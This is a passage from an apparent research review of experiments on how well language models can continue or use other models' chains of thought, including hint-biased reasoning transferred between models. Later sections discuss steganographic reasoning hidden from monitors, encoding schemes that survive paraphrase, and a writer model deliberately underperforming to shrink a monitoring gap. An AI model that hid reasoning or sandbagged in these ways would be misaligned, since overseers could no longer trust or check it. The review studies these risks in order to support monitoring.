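Li and Goyal's other test, "guidability", comes closer to testing whether the answer can be recovered. They chose mathematics problems that the receiving model had solved at most once in eight attempts, then began that model's reasoning with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a chain of thought from a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B). They tested ten receiving models, leaving out the best five because those failed too few problems.

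These are averages over the ten readers. The first two columns of results cover each reader's own unsolved problems, and the last covers problems that all ten failed:

| Share of the chain revealed | Solved | Text already contained the answer | Solved, problems that all ten failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| 60% | 30.4% | 22.0% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 10.4% |

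Li and Goyal stress the last column, where no reader averaged more than 9.2% over the four lengths, and conclude that models can't use help to get past the limits of their ability. But the problems in that column are especially hard, because they exclude every problem that even one of the ten readers could solve with any regularity.

The results on the readers' own unsolved problems are less discouraging, but still unclear. The readers solved only 6 to 10 percentage points more of these problems than they would have by copying every stated answer, and they might have solved up to an eighth of them alone. But they didn't copy every stated answer. With 80% of the chain, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its problems, although 46.2% of the texts contained the answer. Li and Goyal report that readers sometimes rejected a correct answer and then followed a wrong approach. The reasoning may therefore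 have helped more often than the difference between the two columns suggests.

Some of the writers' chains may also have been wrong. Li and Goyal describe them as correct, but their stated selection rule requires only that the writer score higher than the reader on benchmarks. By their accuracy figures, QwQ-32B would solve about 70 more of the 1,507 questions than R1-Qwen-32B, but it supplied text for 162 problems that R1-Qwen-32B almost never solved. Unless Li and Goyal used only QwQ-32B's successful attempts, many of these texts would have led to a wrong answer, and a reader that followed them would have failed too.

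Other experiments make a general ceiling seem unlikely. Cheng and colleagues found that weaker readers often succeeded before the text stated the answer. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the first 20% of a stronger model's chain on AIME problems, and its accuracy improved noticeably. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a model's success rate on hard problems from MATH rose from 9.1% with no help to 79.0% when it was given the longest partial solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 128 attempts. The opening of a human-written solution led to at least one success on some of these problems, but no opening they tried worked on the others.

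### Did the readers follow the text?

Li and Goyal tested whether unfamiliar text was the obstacle by giving readers the same kind of help on problems the readers could always solve alone. The readers still solved 98% to almost 100% of them, and Li and Goyal conclude that the limit is the readers' ability. But a reader would score just as well if it ignored the text and solved the problems from scratch. The result therefore shows that unfamiliar text does little harm on easy problems, but it doesn't show that readers can use such text on hard ones.

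Comparing a reader's results with different writers is a more informative test of whether unfamiliar wording is the main obstacle. If it were, the reader should do best with the model whose outputs it was trained on. Qwen3-1.7B solved 25.6% of its problems with text from Qwen3-235B, one of its teachers, and 33.4% with text from DeepSeek-R1. The problems differed somewhat between writers, but these results show no sign of an advantage from familiarity.

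The coding results help separate what was in the text from what the reader added, because Li and Goyal compared readers that could continue reasoning with readers that had to answer at once. Their conclusion that models can't genuinely continue from another model's text is stronger than their figures support. Averaged over seven readers and all four lengths, readers solved 46.7% of the tasks when they could continue and 40.6% when they couldn't. With 20% of the chain, OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 29.4% when it could continue and 10.4% when it couldn't. Alone, it had solved at most 12.5% of these tasks. Even if the tasks it could solve from the text and the tasks it could solve alone never overlapped, they would add up to only 22.9%, so some successes probably needed both the text and further reasoning.

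### Effects of training

Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models on correct solutions from three teachers. The three groups of students scored similarly on ordinary problems and when a stronger model helped them, but students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered from distractions less often than students of QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. AM-Thinking-32B's students therefore picked up its weakness even though the solutions they trained on had correct answers.

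Reinforcement learning largely fixed this. It raised the AM-Thinking students' recovery from distractions by 15 to 29 points and their success when given a stronger model's text by 8 to 9 points. Their ordinary benchmark scores also rose by 5 to 8 points, so the second gain may mostly reflect better problem-solving. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning works because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts, whereas the teachers' solutions show only successful attempts.

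Training on 600 to 800 carefully selected solutions had a less predictable effect. Recovery from distractions varied widely between saved versions of the same model, even when their benchmark scores were similar.

### Continuing within and across families

Lu and colleagues had Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B write solutions to the 5,000 test problems in MATH. Two smaller models, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, continued both sets of solutions.

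Lu and colleagues chose where to cut each solution by the confidence of the model that wrote it, instead of by length. A token's log-probability is close to zero if the model was confident in it and strongly negative if it wasn't. They added these values up along the solution and cut where the running total reached 25%, 50% and 75% of the final total. A low-confidence passage therefore accounts for more of the total than a high-confidence passage of the same length.

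They scored the finished solutions by whether the final answer was correct and by the average rating a separate model gave the steps. The table shows accuracy, with the change from the reader's own score in brackets. Working alone, Gemma-3-1B scored 36.3% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.8%.

| Writer | Cut | Gemma-3-1B continues | Llama-3.1-8B continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 25% | 41.8% (+5.5) | 43.6% (−4.2) |
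| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 49.9% (+13.6) | 53.2% (+5.5) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 75% | 55.3% (+19.0) | 63.8% (+16.0) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25% | 36.2% (−0.1) | 42.2% (−5.6) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 38.5% (+2.2) | 46.3% (−1.5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 42.0% (+5.7) | 50.1% (+2.3) |

Whether the reader and writer belong to the same family looks much less decisive once each reader's own score is subtracted, although Lu and colleagues conclude that it plays "a decisive role". Gemma-3-1B gained more than Llama-3.1-8B from both writers at every cut, and Llama-3.1-8B did better with Gemma's text than with text from its own family.

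A fairer test compares how much more Gemma's text helped each reader than Llama's text did. At the three cuts, the Gemma reader scored 5.6, 11.4 and 13.3 points higher with Gemma's text than with Llama's, and the Llama reader scored 1.4, 7.0 and 13.7 points higher. A family match may therefore add about 4 points at the first two cuts, but it adds nothing at the last. Bachmann and colleagues also found that text transferred somewhat better within a family but still worked across families.

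Lu and colleagues base part of their case on a measure of relative gain, but the values they publish don't follow from its formula. For Gemma-3-1B continuing Gemma-3-4B's text from the 25% cut, they report a gain of 0.37, but applying the formula to their accuracy figures gives a loss of 0.39.

Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy at the first cut whichever of the two models wrote the partial solution, and it lost slightly more when the writer was a related model. An unfamiliar style is therefore a poor explanation for the loss, and the prompt may be a better one. Lu and colleagues put the partial solution directly after the question, without saying what it was or asking the model to continue it. Qu and colleagues told their model that the text was a partial solution and asked it to complete the solution from where the text stopped.

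### Telling the causes apart

Lu and colleagues' design can't separate the three causes of failure. The writers were wrong on 32% and 39% of the problems, and the accuracy figures don't show whether a reader's wrong answer came from following a wrong solution or failing to follow a right one. The ratings of individual steps could have shown where a continuation went wrong, but averaging them over the whole solution hides this. The average also includes the writer's steps, so it can rise at later cuts even if the reader does no better.

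Li and Goyal's help test comes closer, because it varies how much of the chain the reader sees. If a reader starts to succeed when a particular idea appears, as in Setlur and colleagues' five problems, it probably failed on the shorter text because that idea was missing. Averages over many problems can't show which idea was missing. The distraction test can't identify missing or difficult steps, because the model could already solve every question in it.

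One way to test whether the reader's ability matters is to give the same text to different models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), a strong model that took over a weak model's disrupted reasoning recovered almost fully, while a weak model that took over a strong model's disrupted reasoning gained only about 2%. Rewriting the same steps in the reader's own style would test whether unfamiliar wording matters, but neither Li and Goyal nor Lu and colleagues tried this.

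A capable reader can also fail because it follows a poor text too closely. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had one model start fixing a software bug and another from the same family finish. They always kept the first model's changes to the code, but either passed on the record of its work or removed it. The figures show how much of the gap in success rate between the weaker and the stronger model each pair closed:

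| First model → second model | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → Sol | 36% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → Luna | 79% | 53% |

The models that were better at programming did worse when given the weaker models' record. The weaker models improved when given the stronger models' record, so they could evidently use reasoning they hadn't written.

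Training a model to write helpful reasoning can also make that reasoning useful to models from other families. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take turns reasoning with a copy of itself, then paired it with stronger models that had not taken part in the training. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, accuracy rose by 11.5 points for Kimi K2.6 and by 5.2 or 17.7 points for Nemotron 3 Ultra, depending on its reasoning setting. Some of the gain may come from the procedure, which ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, whereas the models working alone had to reach one unprompted.

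## Biased reasoning moved to related and unrelated models

Li and Goyal mostly gave readers text that led towards correct answers, which a reader may partly know already. Macar and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier, largely avoids this problem. A hint had led their writer towards a wrong answer, and the reader got the writer's reasoning without the hint.

### Removing the hint and keeping the reasoning

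DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, wrote the chains of thought. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on academic and professional subjects. The hints came from Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). A typical hint is "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D".

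To choose their 40 problems, Macar and colleagues had the model answer each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. They kept problems where the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer it suggested. They manually selected the silent chains, which never mention the hint.

The researchers cut each chain after every sentence, had the model continue 100 times from each cut, and counted how often it chose the hinted answer. The prompt no longer contains the hint, so the hint can affect the answer only through the transplanted sentences. A forum post about the experiment, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives the example of a 30-sentence chain. If the model chooses the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences, those sentences have added 20 percentage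 points.

The rise along the chain was usually gradual. If the reader had only been copying a stated answer, the rise would have come all at once at the sentence that stated it, so the earlier reasoning must have had some effect. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases the model's choices at each step about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains, so the bias lies partly in doubts that the model didn't write down.

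But a chain may end in the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. On 28 of these problems, the model chose the hinted answer about 30% of the time without any hint. If a hint raised that rate to 40%, about three in four of the chains ending in that answer would probably have ended there without it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dealt with this by making each model always choose its most probable next token, so that it gave one fixed answer to each prompt. They looked at cases in which adding a hint changed that answer. Let c be the chain the model wrote without the hint and c′ the one it wrote with the hint. The effect carried by the text is the average of:

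P(hinted answer | question, c′) − P(hinted answer | question, c)

With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for three small models on all three sets of questions. It was sometimes larger than the effect of showing the model the hint and keeping its unhinted chain. Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models, was an exception when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata, because its hinted chains made the hinted answer less likely.

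Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to identify which chains mentioned the hint, and it missed about two-thirds of the mentions in a hand-labelled sample. Some of the chains they classified as not mentioning the hint therefore probably did. Macar and colleagues selected their chains manually, which is more reliable here, so the two experiments support each other fairly well.

### How early the text carries the answer

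In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the transplant with the same 14B model and two kinds of misleading sentence. An answer hint names the wrong option, as in "The correct answer is D." An evidence hint is a false medical claim that supports that option, for example about which bile ducts drain a segment of the liver.

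They chose 20 silent chains for each kind of hint, cut them every four sentences and sampled 30 continuations at each cut. The chance of the hinted answer typically reached 50% when the chain was 35% complete with evidence hints, and 72% complete with answer hints. Answer hints may take longer because the model has to find its own support for a bare answer, whereas a false medical claim gives it something to reason from.

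Linzmayer and Elhadad caution that they did not compare their results with ordinary chains, which may also settle on an answer late. The late rise after answer hints may therefore have little to do with the hint.

They also ran the reverse test, leaving the hint in the prompt and supplying chains in which the model had seen the hint, never mentioned it and chosen a different answer. With the complete chain, the chance of the hinted answer fell to 3% for evidence hints and 28% for answer hints. The chain's text can therefore also counteract a hint that the model reading it sees in the prompt.

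### Two smaller readers

In all these experiments, the model was given its own reasoning. In May 2026 a researcher published a small replication that used other models, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*. It gives the 14B model's chains to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, again with 100 continuations at each cut.

The 1.5B model is closely related to the writer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 samples. Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B separately.

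The researcher found that the 47 entries in the original data covered only 38 different questions. The replication uses 36 different questions, 28 of which also have results for the writer. As a control, the researcher gave both readers correct reasoning that the 14B model had written without a hint, using 37 questions and 25 continuations at each cut.

The table shows how often each model chose the answer that the text led to:

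| Reader | Reasoning | No text | Complete text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B writer | Hinted, wrong | 30.3% | 99.3% | +69.0 points |
| 1.5B relative | Hinted, wrong | 28.7% | 92.5% | +63.8 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted, wrong | 30.6% | 77.1% | +46.5 points |
| 1.5B relative | Correct | 33.4% | 90.7% | +57.3 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct | 36.4% | 84.1% | +47.6 points |

Both readers usually reached the writer's wrong answer, although neither had seen the hint or any mention of it. So a different model can also recover an answer from reasoning that leaves out why the writer chose it.

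This test includes a no-reasoning baseline, which Aggarwal and colleagues' test of wrong answers lacked, so chance and shared mistakes can't account for the gains of 46 to 64 points.

Copying might account for much of the final rates. They come from complete chains, most of which probably state their answer near the end, and small models like those Garcia tested often copy an answer stated there. The researcher plotted the rates for chains cut off earlier but gave figures only for the two ends of the range.

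Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. It may only be incomplete, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. To support this, they sampled many chains per question and found that the chance of at least one mentioning the professor hint rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples for Gemma-3-4B, though it stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Their distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help a reader who has only one chain. If that chain omits the hint, the reader gets the biased answer without the reason for it, whether or not the model would have mentioned the hint on another attempt.

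### Resistance and the reader's own answer

The gains from correct reasoning were close to those from hinted reasoning, so neither reader seems to have followed the biased text much less than the correct text. Qwen3's averages, however, combine problems where it followed the text almost completely with others where it hardly followed it at all.

The researcher sorted the 35 problems that had both kinds of text by how Qwen3 responded:

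| Qwen3 followed | Problems | Hinted answer: alone → with hinted text | Correct answer: alone → with correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct text | 7 | 1% → 15% | 49% → 98% |
| Only the hinted text | 6 | 34% → 97% | 5% → 23% |
| Both texts | 18 | 41% → 96% | 33% → 97% |
| Unclear | 4 | – | – |

The researcher concludes that Qwen3 resists text that contradicts the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is correct. This fits the first row fairly well, since Qwen3 on its own gave the correct answer about half the time and the hinted answer almost never. In the second row it resisted correct reasoning in much the same way, so its resistance in the first row may not reflect good judgement.

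The idea that Qwen3 already favoured the hinted answer in the second row is less convincing. Alone, it chose that answer 34% of the time, less than the 41% in the third row, where it followed both texts. In both of the first two rows, Qwen3 almost never gave the resisted answer by itself. It may be resisting conclusions to which it gives very low probability, even without a firm answer of its own.

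Copying alone can't explain this split, because a stated answer is equally easy to copy whether the reader model rates it as likely or unlikely. Qwen3 could continue reasoning after the transplanted text, so it could have rejected the writer model's conclusion.

The groups are small, and the researcher formed them from the results before comparing Qwen3's starting answers. A more convincing test would use a reader's starting answers to predict which texts it will resist, then check the prediction on new problems.

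A smaller concern is that the scoring program missed about 6% of Qwen3's answers, mostly because of their format. The researcher reran the three worst-affected problems and found that the hinted option was about as common among the missed answers as among the others.

### Is the relative easier to persuade?

The 1.5B relative followed both the hinted and the correct text on 29 of the 35 problems (83%), while Qwen3 did so on 18 (51%). The gap is probably too large to be chance, but shared lineage is only one possible explanation.

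The researcher suggests the choice of problems as one explanation. Macar and colleagues kept problems on which a hint could sway the 14B model, and a model with similar training may be easy to sway on the same ones. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* cites results in which a hint changed DeepSeek-R1's answer on only 4% to 15% of MMLU questions, so these problems are far from typical. But the two related models' baselines for the hinted answer sometimes differ widely. They were 8% for the 14B model and 79% for the 1.5B model on one problem, and 42% and 11% on another.

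The researcher also suggests that distillation leaves a model with weaker opinions of its own. That can't easily explain the difference, because Qwen3-1.7B is also distilled. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained its small models on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, then trained them to match a larger model's token probabilities on text the small models had generated.

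The starting models may matter more. DeepSeek built the 1.5B model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model that may rarely favour one answer strongly on the other subjects in MMLU. Without any added text, the two readers chose the correct answer about equally often, but Qwen3 may still have favoured its answers more strongly on individual problems.

The experiment used only one related model and one unrelated model, so it can't separate these explanations from an effect of lineage. The researcher proposes testing the 1.5B model on random MMLU questions, or on questions where Qwen3 is easy to sway. If the related model still followed the writer more often than Qwen3 did, the choice of questions would be a much less likely cause.

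Qwen3 is also still somewhat related to the writer. Alibaba developed both Qwen3 and the Qwen2.5 models that the other two models are based on, and may have reused much of the training data. The 46-point gain shows that biased reasoning can influence a model outside the writer's immediate family, but a Llama or Gemma reader would better test transfer to an unrelated model. Both readers are also very small, and a larger model might reject more of the text.

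### Noticing that the reasoning is biased

Stronger models may struggle to spot the bias, though. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes informal tests in which models looked for the flaw in the 14B model's hinted reasoning. Weaker models consistently found nothing wrong. Frontier models often accepted the argument too, even though they could easily answer the question on their own.

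Linzmayer and Elhadad measured detection more systematically on their medical questions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the 14B model's reasoning, but not the hint, and had it rate how likely it was that something outside the medical evidence had influenced the answer. GPT-4.1-mini rated a biased chain higher than an unhinted one 78% of the time when the biased chain mentioned the hint, and 59% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Giving GPT-4.1-mini a description of typical warning signs didn't help with chains that didn't mention the hint.

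The forum post reports that a simple classifier using only word frequencies distinguished hinted from unhinted chains with 65% to 75% accuracy. Hinted chains contained fewer words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "maybe".

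## Comparing what the writer and an outside reader get from the same text

In the test of hinted reasoning, the gain from complete chains was 69.0 points for the 14B writer, 63.8 for its 1.5B relative and 46.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, though the models were tested on partly different questions. The relative gained about 5 points less than the writer, and Qwen3 about 22 less. Without the writer's figure, it would be hard to judge whether Qwen3's gain was large or small.

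Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a formal measure in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. They worry that a model could write reasoning that is useful to itself but not to anyone monitoring it.

### Usable information and the gap

Usable information is defined for a particular class of readers:

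usable information = best score with the question and the text − best score with the question alone

"Best" means the highest average score that any reader in the class could reach. A French text contains no usable information for readers who know only English, even if a French speaker could learn a lot from it. If the score is accuracy and the class is a single model, the recovery gain estimates usable information. Anwar and colleagues estimate it with two prompts, one that includes the text and one that doesn't, and ask for an immediate answer in both.

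The gap is the usable information the writer gets from the text minus the usable information an outside reader gets. The normalised gap is this difference divided by the writer's usable information, which gives the share that the outside reader misses.

One of their tasks is to follow a coin through a series of flips and say which side is up at the end. They trained three versions of a model on it. One reasons in plain words, one uses a small private vocabulary, and one uses a larger private vocabulary. The large-vocabulary version gained 52 points of accuracy from its own reasoning, and the small-vocabulary version gained 37 points from the same text:

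gap = 52 − 37 = 15 points

normalised gap = 15 / 52 = 0.29

The small-vocabulary version therefore missed a little under a third of what the text was worth to its writer. These are the results for four pairs:

| Writer | Outsider | Writer's gain | Outsider's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabulary | Plain | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Large vocabulary | Small vocabulary | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
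| Small vocabulary | Plain | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |
| Plain | Plain | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

The gap was close to zero when the writer and outsider were the same model, and 0.92 when the outsider knew none of the larger vocabulary. The outsider lacked two of the writer's words in both middle rows, but missed far more in one than in the other. Perhaps a model that has learned some private words can guess others more easily. Whatever the reason, testing an outsider is a more reliable way to measure what it misses than counting the words it doesn't know.

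The score in these experiments is correctness, not agreement with the writer's answer.

### Outsiders that gain more than the writer

The gap can also be negative. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning on school arithmetic, academic multiple-choice questions and the coin task, and Anwar and colleagues made a growing share of the words unreadable to the outsider. When the outsider was an identical model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. When it was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the gap started below zero, because the smaller model started from a weaker baseline and gained more from readable text than the writer did.

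The medical questions that Pal and colleagues used give an extreme example. DAPO-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose from 38% to 41% with its own filtered reasoning, while the 1.5B model's rose from 10% to 31% with the same text. The gap is 3 − 21 = −18 points, and the normalised gap is −6, but the small model was still 10 points less accurate than the writer. GPT-OSS-20B did slightly worse with its own reasoning than with none, so its normalised gap can't sensibly be calculated.

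The gap can therefore be negative even when some of the text's content is private to the writer. Suppose a text raises the writer's score by 10 points through a code that only the writer can read, and raises a weak outsider's score by 30 points through ordinary explanation that the writer didn't need. The gap is −20 points, even though the outsider missed everything in the code. The definition therefore requires an outsider about as capable as the writer. This requirement is awkward for oversight, where the reader will often be a weaker and cheaper model.

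### The same text with a different question

Anwar and colleagues also disguised the words in some chains of thought but left the numbers readable, then set two tasks. The gap stayed near zero when the outside reader had to predict the answer to the original problem, because the numbers were enough. But the gap rose sharply as the researchers disguised more words when the reader had to say whether the text contained a remark about being tested, which they had inserted in some chains.

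An outside reader can thus recover the answer from a text almost perfectly and still miss the sentence a safety team most needs to see. Nearly all the experiments described so far test only whether readers can recover the answer, so even their best results are weak evidence that a monitor would notice anything else. Anwar and colleagues call their measure's dependence on the chosen task a key shortcoming, and suggest testing each text with a set of questions based on specific threats.

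### Time, style and family

On the coin task, the outsider got closer to the writer's performance as the experimenters made it reason for longer before answering. It also more often worked out explicitly what the private words meant. A gap measured with forced answers therefore partly reflects how quickly a reader can make sense of the text.

Unfamiliar style can widen the gap too. In one experiment, a fine-tuned model hid a fact in short summaries of loan applications using six schemes: two based on formatting, two on wording and two on content. It recovered the fact perfectly under all six, while an outside reader that had learned the same task from ordinary summaries scored 27 to 52 points lower.

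The 52-point difference came from one of the formatting schemes, on which the outside reader scored 48%, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries. When the outside reader first rewrote each summary in its own style, its score rose to 65%. About a third of the difference was therefore unrelated to the hidden fact, so style can matter a good deal, at least for a specialised reader.

The gap between the writer and outside readers also depended on which model the readers were based on. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write reasoning that others couldn't easily read, then asked outsiders to find a secret described in it. They left out texts that gave the secret in plain words. The gap grew as the writer was trained more, but it was smaller for outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5.

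Capability alone doesn't explain why the newer model did no better. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that GPT-5 has stricter guardrails. If guardrails are the reason, the result reflects willingness, since a model that declines to look for a secret scores the same as one that can't find it. Counting refusals separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

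### Training on reworded reasoning

Another way to look for private content is to paraphrase the reasoning and see whether anything is lost. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet learned to reason this way, on the original chains and another copy on the paraphrases. If the originals had carried extra reasoning in their formatting or choice of words, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

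The two copies scored almost the same on MATH. Copies trained to answer with empty reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 first, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

In a reply to a reader, Roger estimated how much hidden reasoning the small difference could conceal. He judged from the paraphrases that they had destroyed at least 20% of any link between wording and later reasoning. The hidden part could then be worth at most five times the observed difference:

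1.4 points / 0.2 = 7 points

Reasoning added more than 50 points in total, so 7 points didn't alarm him. A difference of 5 points would have alarmed him, because it could mean 25 points of hidden reasoning, about half of the total.

The 20% figure is the weakest part of the argument. Anwar and colleagues adapted his paraphrasing prompt and applied it to their six hiding schemes. The fine-tuned model could still read the hidden fact perfectly in three schemes and at least 84% of the time in two more, and it fell to chance in only one. A harsher prompt did more damage to the formatting and wording schemes, but it also changed or dropped relevant facts in 16% of the summaries, such as by turning a yearly expense into a monthly one. Neither prompt had much effect on the two schemes based on content, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning keeps the signal. If the paraphraser destroys none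 of the signal, no multiple of the observed difference gives an upper limit.

Researchers planted these schemes, and a loan summary can probably hold more slanted content than a page of algebra. Roger acknowledges that paraphrasing would miss a code based on meaning, but guesses that current models make little use of such codes. The experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows that the test can miss hidden content, but doesn't show that it did so with Claude.

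The training step adds another uncertainty, because the base model may fail to learn a code from 10,000 examples even if the original model used it. Both copies would then score alike. Rewording the reasoning while the model is still producing it would avoid this problem, but an exploratory attempt lowered performance. Splitting the reasoning into chunks without rewording it also lowered performance, so the drop may have come from the disruption.

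Anthropic repeated the training test for Claude Opus 4.6, with 11,000 chains and a paraphraser that reused less of the original text. The two copies performed very similarly on the 2025 AIME problems, and the company concluded that most of what the model uses in its mathematical reasoning is likely understandable to humans. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so even with 16 attempts at each, it would be hard to rule out a difference of a few points, which could matter by Roger's estimate.

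The conclusion also goes further than the test supports. The information that survived was what Claude Sonnet 4 preserved when paraphrasing, and no person had to follow the result. If the writer skips a step that it can fill in from memory, the paraphrase will skip it too. Both trained copies may manage without that step, but an outside reader may not be able to follow the reasoning.

Anthropic ran the test for Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 chains and an internal mathematics benchmark, and again found similar performance. It warned that the likely absence of encoded reasoning doesn't mean the model always writes down what a monitor would need to know. Training may also have affected how readable these chains look. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error that affected both models exposed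 about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which scores a model's output during training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not the reasoning is complete.

### Removing what looks illegible

Some reasoning looks unusual, such as passages from OpenAI's o3 with strange word choices whose purpose is unclear. An experimenter can keep only the legible part of such a chain, make the model answer from that, and see whether its accuracy falls. It fell for some of the models in the work that Sullivan and Koller recount.

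The deletion and paraphrasing tests go wrong in different ways. A paraphraser may leave hidden content in place, so a good score can be falsely reassuring. When deletion lowers accuracy, the cause could be the loss of the nonsense, the loss of ordinary steps mixed in with it, or the shorter, oddly broken text that remains. Deletion also tests only whether the writer needed the passage, and an outsider might have been able to use it too.

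Neither test is very informative unless the illegible text comes from the model itself rather than from how it was hosted. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose reported that DeepSeek's R1 often lapsed into gibberish. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it. Jose used a host called Targon, and the researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another, Novita, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. In both runs, R1 attempted each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times without answer options, and GPT-4o judged legibility.

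With Targon, 20.3% of the chains scored 7 or more for illegibility, while none did with Novita and 0.5% scored 5 or more. Novita also gave fewer wrong answers on the questions where Targon's chains had been least legible (48%, compared with Targon's 78%). The most likely explanation is that a fault in Targon's set-up caused most of the gibberish, rather than the model using a private language.

Jose found this convincing and agreed that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thinks models get some use out of illegible text, and the new run doesn't refute that. Nostalgebraist points out that the run suggests gibberish helps less than legible reasoning would, but that he didn't test whether it helps less than stopping early. When Jose took 100 samples on each of 100 questions, more legible chains were hardly more likely to reach the right answer overall, though legibility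 seemed to help on some questions and hurt on others.

The judge is another problem. Jose had heard that it marked some reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the limits of such judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

Comparing how much a text helps its writer and an outside reader would be a better test than asking a judge how legible it looks. If a strange passage helps neither, it is probably junk. If it helps both, it only looks illegible. If it helps the writer but not an equally capable outside reader, even one given time to think, it probably contains information that only the writer can use. The rerun had no outside reader, so it can't distinguish these cases.

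### Small gaps and shared habits

A small gap is reassuring only if the outside reader doesn't share the writer's private habits. A copy of the writer shares all of them, so there will be no gap however obscure the text is. In the coin task, the gap was about zero when the large-vocabulary version read its own reasoning, but the plain version got almost nothing from the same text.

Related models may come close to this. In the hinted-reasoning test, the normalised gap was about 0.08 for the 1.5B relative and 0.33 for Qwen3-1.7B. An experimenter who had tried only the relative would have concluded that an outside reader gets almost as much from the text as the writer does. Shared habits are only one possible reason for the difference, but the result can depend heavily on which outsider is chosen. The paraphrasing tests have the same weakness, because an earlier Claude model reworded the text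 and may have recognised and kept habits it shares with the writer.

Readers less closely related to the writer give better evidence against a code private to one model family. The reasoning that Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write is an example, since it also made the right answer more probable for GPT-2. Habits shared by nearly all models are harder to detect than such a code. For instance, if nearly all models pick up a signal in the tone of a loan summary, the comparison may show no gap between the writer and any of them.

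The writer could also shrink the gap by deliberately doing badly when it reads its own text. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to fake convincingly, because the writer would have to match the score of an outside reader whose identity the experimenter can keep secret. But models are getting better at related skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

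Anwar and colleagues recommend using several outside readers of different strengths. If a gap between writer and reader persists even with very capable readers, it is more likely to come from content private to the writer than from a reader's weakness. They suggest using human readers, or models that approximate human understanding, if the aim is for people to follow the reasoning.

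## How shared data, conventions and weights raise agreement

A writer and a reader can give the same answer because of what they had in common before the reader saw any text. If they trained on similar data, they may already make the same mistakes. If they learned the same conventions, the reader may pick up the writer's conclusion from the text's tone or layout without following its argument. If they have similar weights, the numbers that training adjusts, they may respond to a text similarly.

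Subtracting a no-reasoning baseline removes most of the effect of shared mistakes, because the reading model makes those mistakes even without the chain of thought. It can't remove the effects of shared conventions or weights, which appear only when the model has a chain of thought to read.

### Which models read which

The main experiments differ in how closely their writers and readers are related, and in how they handle the other problems described so far:

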